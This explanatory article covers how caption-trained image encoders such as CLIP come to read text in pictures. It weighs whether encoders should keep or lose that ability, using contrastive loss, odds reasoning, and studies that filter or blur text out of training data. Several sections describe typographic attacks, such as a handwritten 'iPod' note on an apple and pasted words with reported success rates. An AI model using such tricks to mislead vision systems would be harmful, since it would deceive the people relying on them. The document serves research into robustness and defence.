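# Whether image encoders should keep or lose the ability to read text in pictures

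## How an image encoder trained on captions learns to read

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, which other programs use to search, sort or describe the picture. Many current encoders learned from pictures on the web and their captions. This kind of training follows CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and others have since extended into a family of encoders.

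Image encoders trained on captions respond to words that appear in a picture, such as the name over a shop or the print on a T-shirt, although their developers did not set out to teach them this. The ability is useful in programs that handle receipts or road signs, but it can also cause errors. When a sheet of paper with a word on it is stuck to an object, the encoder's output can fit the word better than the object. Some researchers therefore train encoders to read more, while others try to remove the ability. Knowing how encoders learn to read helps in judging between these approaches.

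### Training on pairs

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder for the picture and a text encoder for the caption, and each produces an embedding, a vector of fixed length. Training adjusts both networks until a picture and its own caption get vectors that point in similar directions.

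In each training step, the program draws a batch of N picture-caption pairs (32,768 for CLIP). It computes an embedding for every picture and every caption, scales each one to length 1, and takes the cosine of the angle between each picture's embedding and each caption's (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). This gives an N × N table of similarity scores. For CLIP, the table has a little over a billion scores, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs.

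Each row of the table is in effect a multiple-choice question: given this picture, which of the captions came with it? The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is for row *i*

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,t\,s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,s_{ij}}}$$

where *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and *t* is a scaling factor which training also adjusts, up to a cap of 100. The fraction is the probability that the system gives to the true caption. When it is close to 1 the loss is close to zero, and when wrong captions compete the loss grows. The program does the same for the columns (given this caption, which picture?), averages the two, and changes the weights of both networks slightly in the direction that lowers the result. Then it draws the next batch.

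### Naming a picture with no training on the labels

Once the two encoders produce similar embeddings for a picture and its matching caption, they can classify pictures into categories they weren't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each candidate label as a short caption, typically "A photo of a ..." with the label filled in, and the text encoder turns these captions into embeddings. The predicted label is the one whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's embedding.

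A photograph of a green apple might have similarities of 0.28 with the label "apple", 0.25 with "iPod" and 0.22 with "dog" (made-up but plausible numbers). Multiplying these by 100 gives 28, 25 and 22. Each label's probability is *e* raised to its number, divided by the sum of all three powers. Only the differences between the numbers matter, so we can first subtract 28 from each, which gives e⁰ = 1, e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 and e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.002. Dividing by their sum, 1.052, gives 95.0% for "apple", 4.7% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "dog".

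A difference of 0.03 between two cosines became a twentyfold difference in probability, so a small change in the picture's embedding can switch the model from one confident answer to another. The probabilities also add up to 100% across the labels the user offered, even if none of them describes the picture well.

### Patches, heads and the class token

Most CLIP-type encoders are now vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) brought this design from language processing to pictures in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts a picture into small squares called patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 pixel picture yields 196 of them. It turns each patch into a vector and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position.

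The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads (12 in the "Base" model, 16 in the "Large" one) that work in parallel, and each head computes how much information every position should take from every other. A word on a poster may spread over dozens of patches, and the heads can combine the information from them.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues put one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patches. It corresponds to no part of the picture but collects information from the patches through the layers, and its final state represents the whole picture. In a CLIP vision transformer, one more projection turns that final state into the embedding that is compared with the captions. Letters in a picture can therefore affect a zero-shot answer only through the class token. SigLIP 2, Google's caption-trained successor to CLIP, has no class token and, as *Modernising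 the Compressed-Domain Video Captioner* (2026) explains, ends in a learned probe that pools the patches for the same purpose.

### Why the training rewards reading

Suppose a batch contains several photographs of bakeries, and one of the captions is "Rosie's Bakery on Mill Street". Given the photograph of Rosie's, an encoder that registers only bread and a shop window can narrow the choice to the captions about bakeries, but one that also registers the letters over the door can pick the right caption. This lowers its loss, so training strengthens whatever in the network picked up the letters. The loss formula does not distinguish matches made through lettering from matches made through objects.

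For this to happen often, captions have to repeat words visible in the picture. Web captions do, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) takes its title from this habit. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) points to a looser match between captions and visible text. Text on products, signs and labels tends to appear beside what it names, so a caption that only names the object will also agree with the text.

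Radford and colleagues listed optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into machine-readable characters, among the skills that CLIP had acquired without specific training. Materzyńska and colleagues showed the image encoder pictures of written words, such as "playground" on a white background, and checked whether it placed them near photographs of the thing described. The encoder matched 15.6% of photographs to the correct word across 365 kinds of scene, and 10.6% across the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These scores are low for a classifier, but chance would give less than 0.3%, and nobody had trained the encoder to match pictures with pictures.

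Their other test, of spelling, showed the system a picture of a string of letters and had it find the same string among 20,000 candidates held by the text encoder. It succeeded for 76% of real English words and 62% of random strings of three to eight letters. Random strings have no meaning and had most likely never appeared in a training photograph, so the encoder cannot be relying only on the familiar look of common words. It seems to have something closer to a general ability to recognize letters, along with a weaker link from written words to the look of the things they name.

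### The apple and the iPod

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. The published account came in March 2021 from Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined the image encoder one neuron at a time, a neuron being a single unit whose output rises for some inputs and falls for others. (The version they studied most closely was an older, convolutional design and no transformer, so the effect does not depend on patches and class tokens.)

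One neuron in the encoder responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a face-detecting neuron from an earlier network trained without captions responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. The term "multimodal" for neurons like the first comes from neuroscience, where a 2005 study found cells in the human brain that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name.

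The limits of CLIP's reading fit the caption explanation. Its training text was filtered to English. Some neurons responded to words for thanks in French, German or Spanish, but Goh's team found no case of the encoder connecting a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It reacted to Chinese or Arabic writing mostly as a sign of the region.

Radford suggested using the discovery to attack the model. If a written word activates the same neuron as the thing it names, writing the word might be enough to change the model's answer. In the most famous example, CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple with a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. When OpenAI announced the work, it stressed that this kind of trick, now called a typographic attack, needed only pen and paper, and it called the neurons' generality a possible "double-edged sword".

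In the invented example above, the paper label might raise the similarity for "iPod" from 0.25 to 0.29 and lower "apple" from 0.28 to 0.26, which is enough to give "iPod" a probability of 95%. "Apple" would still come second, far ahead of the other labels, so the result doesn't show that the encoder has stopped registering the fruit. The classifier can only choose from its list of labels, which had no entry for "an apple with a note that reads iPod".

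To measure how often the trick works, the team pasted a word eight times at fixed positions onto ImageNet photographs. A picture of a chihuahua went from 17.5% "Chihuahua", the leading label, to 83.7% "pizza". Over 1,000 photographs, the results reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* varied a great deal with the word:

| Attack word | Wrong label it was meant to produce | Share of attacks that succeeded |
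|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The words changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. But the team had searched for words that worked, either by looking at what individual neurons responded to or by trying short class names one after another. So the table shows what a determined attacker could do to this model in 2021, and an arbitrary word would presumably have had less effect.

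An early reply, *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021), tested CLIP on a long series of hand-made pictures and concluded that it tends to "read first, look later". CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with over 98% confidence. A small "bike" written across a Model T Ford only lowered its confidence in the car, but larger lettering ("mountain bike", "oxcart") changed the answer. In a picture modelled on the children's book *Charlotte's Web*, in which a spider spells out words, CLIP recognised the garden spider with 81% confidence despite the writing. In another series, red letters failed where black ones had worked. The paper has only a picture or two for each effect, too few to estimate how often it occurs, but the results suggest that text competes with the rest of the picture, and that its size, spelling and colour affect how strongly.

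The same sensitivity to text helps when the label is correct. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort (2021) added the correct handwritten word to every picture in a ten-category test set, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. These results all come from the first generation of CLIP, but Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) still find the weakness in much newer models.

### From encoder to assistant

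Image encoders are now often used inside vision-language assistants, which are language models that answer questions about pictures, and few people use them only to pick from a list of labels. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced one such assistant, LLaVA. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into patch vectors, and a small trained layer, the projector, converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. The language model then receives these "visual tokens" together with the user's question. As the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen, so any ability the assistant had to read text in pictures came from CLIP's original training on captions.

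Newer systems have the same three parts. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896 pixel picture into 4,096 patches. The system then averages these down to 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide, so it can read fine print only if enough detail remains after the averaging. Developers now deliberately teach reading, which CLIP picked up by accident. The Qwen team, in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), starts from a SigLIP 2 encoder and then trains all the parts together on data that include about 30 million collected OCR samples and about as many synthetic ones in further languages.

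Much depends on the encoder. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues built 210 assistants from 70 encoders and three language models, and they note that the encoder "determines what visual information is preserved" for the language model to use. Some systems are built differently. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) describes a document reader whose designers replaced its CLIP component with a small language model, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) studies assistants with no separate encoder.

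### What "keep or remove" could mean

The choice between keeping and removing an encoder's ability to read combines three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the encoder should keep information about text at all, so that its output differs between a jar labelled "salt" and the same jar labelled "sugar". If the output is the same for both, no later program can recover the label from it. An assistant for invoices could not work with such an encoder, but a machine that sorts fruit might not need the text.

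If the output does differ, that doesn't settle whether the word should affect how the system identifies the object. A label may be the best evidence of what the white crystals in a jar are. But when an apple is in plain view, a note reading "iPod" should count for almost nothing, and a system could read the note correctly and still answer "apple".

A plain CLIP classifier has no good place to decide how much weight the text in a picture should get. The encoder computes the picture's embedding without access to the labels, so the same vector has to serve a user who wants to know what the fruit is and a user who wants to know what is written on the note. In an assistant, the language model receives the question along with the visual tokens, so it could in principle give the text its proper weight. Whether it does depends partly on where text from the picture travels inside the model, which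 *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) investigates in five assistants. A designer could also pass the question to the encoder itself. Both options require an encoder that can read, because the language model cannot weigh text it never receives.

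## Theory: when a written word is evidence and when it is a shortcut

Reading in CLIP looks like a shortcut, or a spurious correlation, to use two terms from wider research on how neural networks go wrong. These terms fit some cases of reading much better than others.

### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. As an example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. Position, shape and size (the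 moons were smaller) all separated the training pictures, and nothing in the pictures marked shape as the right rule. The people who set the task chose it, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a link between two things that arises by chance or from some third thing, without either causing the other. In the standard example from image recognition, a classifier can learn to answer "cow" whenever it detects grass, because most photographs of cows show them in fields. By contrast, a jar's contents determine its printed label. If the factory had filled the jar with sugar, it would have printed a different word. An apple doesn't determine what is written on a note stuck to it as a prank, though the letters may look the same as those on a label.

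In practice, few researchers apply the causal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found it in only 12. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could cause harm (80), or was not a cue that a person would use (53). In an ordinary kitchen, reading the label on a jar passes all of these tests. The note on the apple is poor evidence of what the fruit is, but reading it still passes the last test, since a person would also read the note and then answer "apple".

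*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of error, makes a distinction that fits this case better. A cue that tends to accompany an object need not be harmful, and people use context too. It becomes harmful when the cue alone can produce the answer, even if the object isn't in the picture. This happened with the apple, so the fault lies in how much weight the model gave the word. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar error with texture, in which networks classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The texture is a real attribute of elephants, but the networks treat it as if it were enough to identify one.

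### What labels are worth in ordinary photographs

Text on a shopfront is often the best clue to what kind of business it is. *Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene-Text Based Fine-Grained Image Classification and Retrieval* (2020) tested classifiers on 28 kinds of business, such as cafés, pharmacies and pizzerias, that look much alike from the street. A classifier that used only the whole picture's appearance scored 63.8 out of 100 in mean average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality. The best classifier that used only the words scored 63.9, counting only pictures in which the software had found words. In a system that also examined separate regions of the picture, adding the words raised the score from 72.9 to 82.5, and adding the positions of words and objects raised it to 85.8. For drink bottles, adding the words raised the score by less, from 75.0 to 77.5.

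Takeshita, Shioyama and Uchida (2020), in *Label or Message*, distinguish labels, which tell people what an object is or contains, from messages, which are only carried by the object. "Taxi" on a car door is a label, and the text on a poster is a message. They ran text-recognition software over 1.7 million photographs and counted which words appeared on which of 600 kinds of object. Some words were strong evidence of what the object was. "Hotel" appeared mostly on buildings, and "coach" or "university" was strong evidence for a bus rather than a train. Words such as "red" and "go" appeared on so many kinds of object that they did not help identify any of them.

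In the same counts, the most common words on iPods were "menu", "music" and "video", which appear on the device's own buttons and screen. Oranges, lemons and pomegranates were among the 40 kinds of object with the least text. A product name on a piece of fruit, like the note on the apple, is therefore rare in ordinary photographs, and an encoder trained on web pictures has probably had little chance to learn that such a note is weak evidence of what the object is.

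### The apple in odds

Odds give a way to work out how much a label should count. The numbers that follow are illustrative. The rule is

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds from the look} \times \frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{iPod})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{apple})}$$

where both odds are for iPod against apple. (It assumes that the look and the label are separate pieces of evidence.)

Suppose the object's appearance favours apple by 50 to 1, and the label "iPod" is 1,000 times likelier to appear on an iPod than on an apple. The odds for iPod are then 1/50 × 1,000, or 20 to 1, so a careful reasoner would answer "iPod", as CLIP does. Now suppose that anyone may stick any label on anything. The label is then as likely on an apple as on an iPod, so the 1,000 becomes 1 and the odds stay at 50 to 1 for apple.

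Even rare pranks can change the answer. Suppose 10% of iPods and 0.01% of apples show the word, which gives the ratio of 1,000. If pranksters put the note on a further one apple in 500, the share of apples with the word rises to 0.21%, the ratio drops to about 48, and apple is again slightly more likely. By contrast, the look of the jar of white crystals favours neither salt nor sugar, so a label that is wrong one time in 20 still gives odds of 19 to 1.

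The right weight for the text thus depends on who could have placed it, what other evidence the picture contains, and what the user is asking. If the user wants to know what is written on the note, the 50 to 1 evidence in favour of apple is irrelevant.

CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so a gap of only 0.039 between an image's similarities to two captions gives odds of 50 to 1, and a gap of 0.069 gives odds of 1,000 to 1. Training on web pictures, where most labels are accurate, determines how far a written word shifts the image's embedding. An encoder could in principle learn to give a handwritten note less weight than a printed logo, but only if its training pictures included enough misleading notes.

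### One vector for two questions

Even if a plain CLIP encoder could tell who wrote the note, its one embedding would still have to serve every question.

In a space with just two directions, one for apple and one for iPod, the labels "apple" and "iPod" are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the fruit in a picture contributes 0.6 and a note reading "iPod" contributes 0.8, the picture's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Its cosine is 0.6 with "apple" and 0.8 with "iPod", so "iPod" comes first both when the user wants to know what is written, which is right, and when the user wants to know what the object is, which is wrong. Weakening the note until the embedding is (0.8, 0.6) puts "apple" first for both questions, which corrects the answer about the object but makes the answer about the written word wrong.

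More directions would help if the encoders represented written words separately from the things they name. The label "a note that reads iPod" could then match the picture while "a photo of an iPod" did not. But a caption that mentions an iPod seldom indicates whether the picture shows the device, the word or both. Ordinary training therefore does little to make encoders separate the two, and the neuron that responded both to spiders and to the word "spider" suggests that encoders often represent them together.

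*Conditional Similarity Networks* (2016) addresses the same problem for notions of similarity in general. It argues that a standard embedding "cannot jointly satisfy the competing semantic aspects", so it assigns different dimensions of one shared embedding to different kinds of similarity and uses a mask to select the dimensions that matter for each comparison. A fixed vector can therefore serve two questions, provided that something after the encoder receives the question and selects the relevant dimensions. Alternatively, the encoder itself can receive the question, as in Mao, Lin and Chu's *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026).

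### What a later stage can undo

The main argument for leaving the ability to read in the encoder is that a later stage can ignore information it receives but cannot recover information the encoder has dropped. Mao and colleagues complain that present assistants lose fine detail in this way. If the encoder passes on separate numbers for the fruit (0.6) and the note (0.8), a later program can answer a question about either one by using its number and ignoring the other.

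An encoder can sometimes drop information without harm. An object's name should stay the same when the object moves across the frame, so an encoder for naming objects can lose some detail about position. Dropping information is harmful when the encoder also loses distinctions that somebody needs, which Geirhos and colleagues call excessive invariance. For example, an encoder would be excessively invariant if it gave the same output for a jar of salt and a jar of sugar.

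The asymmetry argument is weak when no later stage processes the embedding. A plain zero-shot classifier just picks the nearest label, and a search index ranks pictures by the same cosine similarities. If the embedding places the labelled apple among the iPods, nothing corrects the error. If such a system never needs to read, removing the text may well be the better choice.

Even where a later stage exists, it may fail to disregard the text. *QuISE* (2026) describes how vision-language assistants tend to treat text in an image as evidence about its content. The argument also assumes that an encoder can keep the text without losing something else, and whether it can depends on what training rewards.

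### Why CLIP models still learn spurious features

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, argue that training on hundreds of millions of varied captions does not stop an encoder from using unreliable cues. They prove this for a simplified model, with image backgrounds in mind as the cue.

In this model every picture and its caption come from a class *y*, either +1 or −1, and two features. The invariant feature, which stands for the object, varies around *y*. The spurious feature, which stands for the background, varies around μ*a*, where μ is its strength and *a* equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Both encoders are linear, and they train on a simplified version of CLIP's loss. The theorem applies when *p* is close to 1 and μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, where σ² is the variance of the invariant feature. On pictures whose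 background points to the wrong class, the error rate is then at least about 1 − Φ(κ), with

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2 s^2}}$$

Here *s*² is the variance of the spurious feature, and Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below κ.

With σ = 1, *s* = 0.5, μ = 2 and *p* almost 1, κ is −0.4 and the error rate is at least 66%, which is worse than tossing a coin. On pictures whose background suggests the correct label, the companion formula gives an accuracy of at least 98%, so a test set with the usual backgrounds would hardly reveal the problem. The problem arises because the loss rewards whatever helps to pick out the true caption, reliable or not, which is also why CLIP reads shop signs.

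The theorem describes a typographic attack fairly well, though loosely, if *a* stands for a word on the object instead of for the background. Most objects carry no text, so the word would often be missing, whereas a picture always has a background. The theorem also requires a strong spurious feature, which Wang and colleagues interpret as one that fills much of the picture. The attack words that Goh's team pasted onto photographs took up little of the picture, so the theorem would apply only if small letters had an effect far out of proportion to their area.

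To check the theory, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on pictures of nine kinds of object, each shown on its own background colour 80% of the time. CLIP's training method gave no more protection against a change of colours than ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the colour. They also built CounterAnimal, a dataset of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

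The animal photographs are weaker evidence than they look. Wang and colleagues kept the animals and backgrounds on which that same CLIP model's accuracy varied most, which biases any comparison with other kinds of model. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi traced which parts of each picture drove the answer. They could attribute only about 7% of the errors on this dataset to the background, while 60% were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguar and cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also reports that for some models, isolating the animal from its background barely narrows the gap.

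Text seems to be a harder case for CLIP than backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP models more robust to spurious visual cues than simple linear classifiers, but significantly worse when the pictures contained misleading text. Wording the labels more fully helped, particularly against text. This fits a theorem in *SAGE* (2025) that traces part of the error to how closely a label's embedding is tied to the spurious feature, which means rewording the label can reduce the error.

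### Whether reading costs the encoder anything else

Learning to read can also make an encoder worse at recognizing objects. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes tests of this with SimCLR, a training method that matches two altered crops of the same picture and uses no captions. As the researchers laid a greater variety of handwritten digits over ImageNet photographs, SimCLR got better at recognizing the digits and much worse at recognizing the objects. Supervised training on the same pictures, with the object names as labels, hardly reduced object recognition.

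This happens because the loss stops rewarding new features once easy ones already separate the pictures. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that an encoder can minimise this kind of loss while suppressing some features entirely. In its experiments, encoders trained on easy comparisons learned colour well and shape badly, and harder comparisons could change which features they learned.

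Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, ran the test that comes closest to CLIP's situation. They wrote a unique number in digits across the top of each picture and added the same number to its captions. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these pairs matched pictures to captions perfectly when the numbers were present. Without the numbers, it did worse than before fine-tuning, and a smaller model trained from scratch scored zero. Two known remedies for shortcut learning only partly restored performance.

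A unique number is a far better clue than any shop sign, so the experiment shows what the training loss allows, not how much information CLIP discarded in its original training. It still qualifies the asymmetry argument, because if letters displace the object in the embedding, no later stage can recover the object either. The damage also depended on the captions. When Bleeker and colleagues put the numbers only in the pictures, the digits no longer helped to find the right match, and CLIP's scores did not fall.

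## Studies of training data, and experiments that take the text out

Bleeker and colleagues deliberately put the matching numbers into their pictures and captions. Researchers have counted how often ordinary web captions repeat the words in a picture. Several teams have also trained new encoders on data from which they had removed the text, to find out what else changes.

### How often captions repeat the picture

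The largest count covers LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web pictures that many open CLIP models have learned from. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Yiqi Lin, Conghui He and colleagues ran an OCR program over the whole collection. They then compared the transcribed words with each caption:

$$\text{repetition rate} = \frac{\text{number of caption words that also appear in the picture}}{\text{number of caption words}}$$

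If the sign in the photograph of Rosie's reads "Rosie's Bakery", two of the five words in "Rosie's Bakery on Mill Street" appear in the picture, so the rate is 40%.

The program found text in 54.6% of the pictures. In about six out of ten of these, or a third of the whole collection, the caption shared at least one word with the picture. The paper's best-known figure, that about 30% of caption words also appear in the picture, counts near matches to allow for letters the program misread. Counting only exact matches lowers the share from 30.5% to 15.4%. The true share probably lies between the two, because exact matching misses misread words and near matching includes some chance resemblances.

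Lin's team sorted the collection into groups of similar-looking pictures and found text in every group. Large text was more likely than small text to appear in the caption as well.

A much smaller count, done by eye, adds something that the program could not supply. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, looked at 500 random LAION pairs and judged what in each picture matched the caption:

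| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The objects; the picture has no text | 46.7% |
| The objects; the picture also has unrelated text, such as a website's name | 9.8% |
| Both the objects and the text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

The text matched the caption in about 40% of pairs, and in half of those nothing else did. Book covers are the typical text-only match. In a picture of a wine bottle labeled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine", both the text and the rest of the picture match the caption, and the label is good evidence of what the bottle holds. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is below five percentage points, and the 40% total agrees fairly well with the automatic count.

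### What happens when CLIP chooses the data

LAION's builders used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the picture-caption pairs they found on the web. They computed the cosine similarity between each picture and its caption, known as the CLIP score, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.28. This was meant to remove captions unrelated to their pictures. But an encoder that can read will also give a high score to a picture that only spells out its caption.

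When Lin's team ranked the pairs in each group by CLIP score, posters, book covers, advertisements and slides scored highest. To check whether the lettering caused the high scores, they erased it, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and scored the altered pictures against the same captions. Erasing any part of a picture damages it, so as a control they also erased arbitrary areas, using the outlines of lettering from other pictures.

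Unaltered pictures with text scored 0.336 on average, and pictures without text scored 0.322. Erasing the words that the caption repeated lowered the average to 0.299, while erasing the borrowed outlines left it at 0.334. After CLIP's scaling, the 0.035 difference between the two erasure results changes the odds between two captions by a factor of about 33. Some pairs, however, scored higher without their text, for instance where it was a watermark or a name on a bag that the caption didn't mention.

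This could create a feedback loop. OpenAI's encoder learned to read from web captions, so it gives higher scores to pairs whose image repeats text from the caption. A threshold on its scores lets more of these pairs into the new dataset, including some whose objects fit the caption badly. An encoder trained on that dataset sees more examples that teach reading, and if somebody then uses it to filter the next dataset, the bias toward repeated text can grow again.

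There is some evidence for the second half of the loop. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin's team made pictures of single words on plain backgrounds and measured how similar each encoder found the picture and the word. OpenCLIP, the open model trained on LAION-2B, averaged 0.368, and OpenAI's CLIP averaged 0.317. There is also less repetition in CC12M, a collection of captioned pictures built with fixed rules and no CLIP scores. About 37% of its pictures contain text, and 6.2% of its caption words are exact repeats.

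It is harder to say how much the filter contributes. With all lettering erased, pictures with text still averaged 0.297, above LAION's threshold, so a typical pair would have passed without the lettering. Encoders can also learn to read without filtering. One trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for choosing training data, scored 0.338 on the pictures of words, higher than OpenAI's own encoder. The rules used to build CC12M also differ from LAION's procedure in more ways than not using CLIP. A cleaner test would filter the same web pages both ways and train the same encoder on each result.

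The case against CLIP scores is stronger when researchers use them to select the best part of a dataset. Lin's team erased all the text from the pictures and built sets of three million pairs according to how much the score changed. Pairs whose score fell by 0.3 or more had averaged 0.376 before the text was erased, while those whose score rose had averaged 0.319. Despite the first set's much higher original scores, a ResNet-50 (an older, convolutional kind of encoder) trained on it named 0.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 18.1% for one trained on the second set.

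Maini and colleagues found that keeping only the raw DataComp web pairs with the highest CLIP scores raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. But on 64 million pairs from LAION, which had already passed through a CLIP filter once, keeping the top half lowered accuracy slightly, from 26.3% to 25.7%. This is probably because the first filter removes captions that don't match their pictures, and the remaining differences in score mostly reflect text in the pictures.

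### Dropping the pictures or blurring the letters

If repeated text is the problem, researchers can remove the pictures that contain text, or keep them and make the text illegible. *Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches at Apple. Its dataset had 1.1 billion image-text pairs, mostly from the web, and a text detector marked about 40% of the pictures as containing text.

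They trained the same encoder, a Base-size vision transformer, on four versions of this collection. Every run took 340,000 steps of about 32,000 pairs each, on 256 of Google's TPU chips. That is about 11 billion pairs per run, counting repeats, or about ten passes through the full collection and about sixteen through the smaller versions.

For the attack test, the team pasted a wrong class name at a random position on each of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. They chose a class that OpenAI's CLIP tended to confuse with the right one.

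| Training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with an attack word |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.7 billion pairs chosen at random | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion pairs, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| The 0.7 billion pairs with no detected text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

An attack word lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points for the ordinary encoder and by two for the one trained without text. The result for the randomly chosen set shows that having fewer pairs doesn't explain this difference. With a larger encoder, training without text protected just as well (74.6% accuracy under attack, against 41.5% with ordinary training), but the gain in clean accuracy shrank from 2.1 points to 0.3.

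The blurred version is the most informative of the four, because it removes the letters but keeps the pictures. Clean accuracy did not improve, so the gain from filtering seems to come more from removing book covers and posters than from removing letters. Without those images, the encoder trains for the same number of steps on photographs that look more like ImageNet's. Blurring also leaves image-caption pairs that nobody could match, such as a book cover captioned with a title that is no longer legible.

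It is less clear why blurring protected so much less than filtering against attack words, and Cao and colleagues did not investigate this. The detector probably missed some lettering, and the blurred collection still had all the captions that repeat text, so learning to read whatever stayed legible would have helped the encoder match pictures to captions. Filtering removes the whole pair if the detector finds any text in the picture, so a missed word does no harm as long as the detector finds another. If this explanation is right, the blurred version is not a real test of an encoder that never learned to read.

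A direct reading test would have settled that, but the study did not include one. Cao and colleagues measured object naming, the matching of pictures with captions, and resistance to attack words. They concede that their filtered encoder may have lost the ability to read, and they suggest leaving text to a separate OCR program. That is reasonable for a system that already runs one. For an assistant that relies on its image encoder alone, the study shows the benefit of removing text but not how much reading ability is lost.

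### Whether the letters or the captions do the damage

A picture with text on it may be bad training material because of the letters, because of a caption that only repeats them, or because such pictures tend to show few objects. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* goes some way towards separating these. Lin's team trained Base-size vision transformers from scratch on sets of 12 million LAION pairs, using one machine with eight graphics processors, and tested them on ImageNet:

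| 12 million training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 31.4% |
| No text in the picture | 37.0% |
| Text in every picture | 12.9% |
| Text in every picture, no word of it in the caption | 30.2% |
| At least 30% of caption words in the picture | 5.9% |
| All caption words in the picture | 2.1% |

Pictures full of text were nearly as useful for training as random pictures, as long as the captions did not repeat any of the text. When the captions did repeat it, accuracy fell sharply. This agrees with the results Bleeker and colleagues got when they added numbers to the pictures but not to the captions.

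The sets still differ in more than their captions. Pairs with much repetition include many covers and posters, and their captions are shorter. The damage was also much smaller on CC12M, where a vision transformer trained on three million pairs reached 11.3% when all the pictures contained text and 14.2% when the pictures were random. Something about LAION's text-heavy pairs makes them poor training material, and the CLIP filter may be part of the reason.

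Maini and colleagues controlled for differences between the pictures by adding the text themselves. They started with 180,000 ImageNet photographs and their original web captions, then added more image-caption pairs, one kind at a time. Three kinds used versions of the same photographs with no text, with a few words from an unrelated caption pasted on, or with their own title pasted on, so only the text differed. For comparison, the team also made two kinds of pairs with random, unrelated pictures, one with the caption's title pasted on and one with no text.

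The study trained a small encoder on each mixture three times, for 600 steps each time, and tested it on ten kinds of object. It measured usefulness as the change in accuracy per million added pairs. Photographs without text scored +0.23, those with unrelated text +0.24, and those with their own title +0.27. Random pictures that carried the title scored −0.89, about the same as the plainly mismatched pairs at −0.80.

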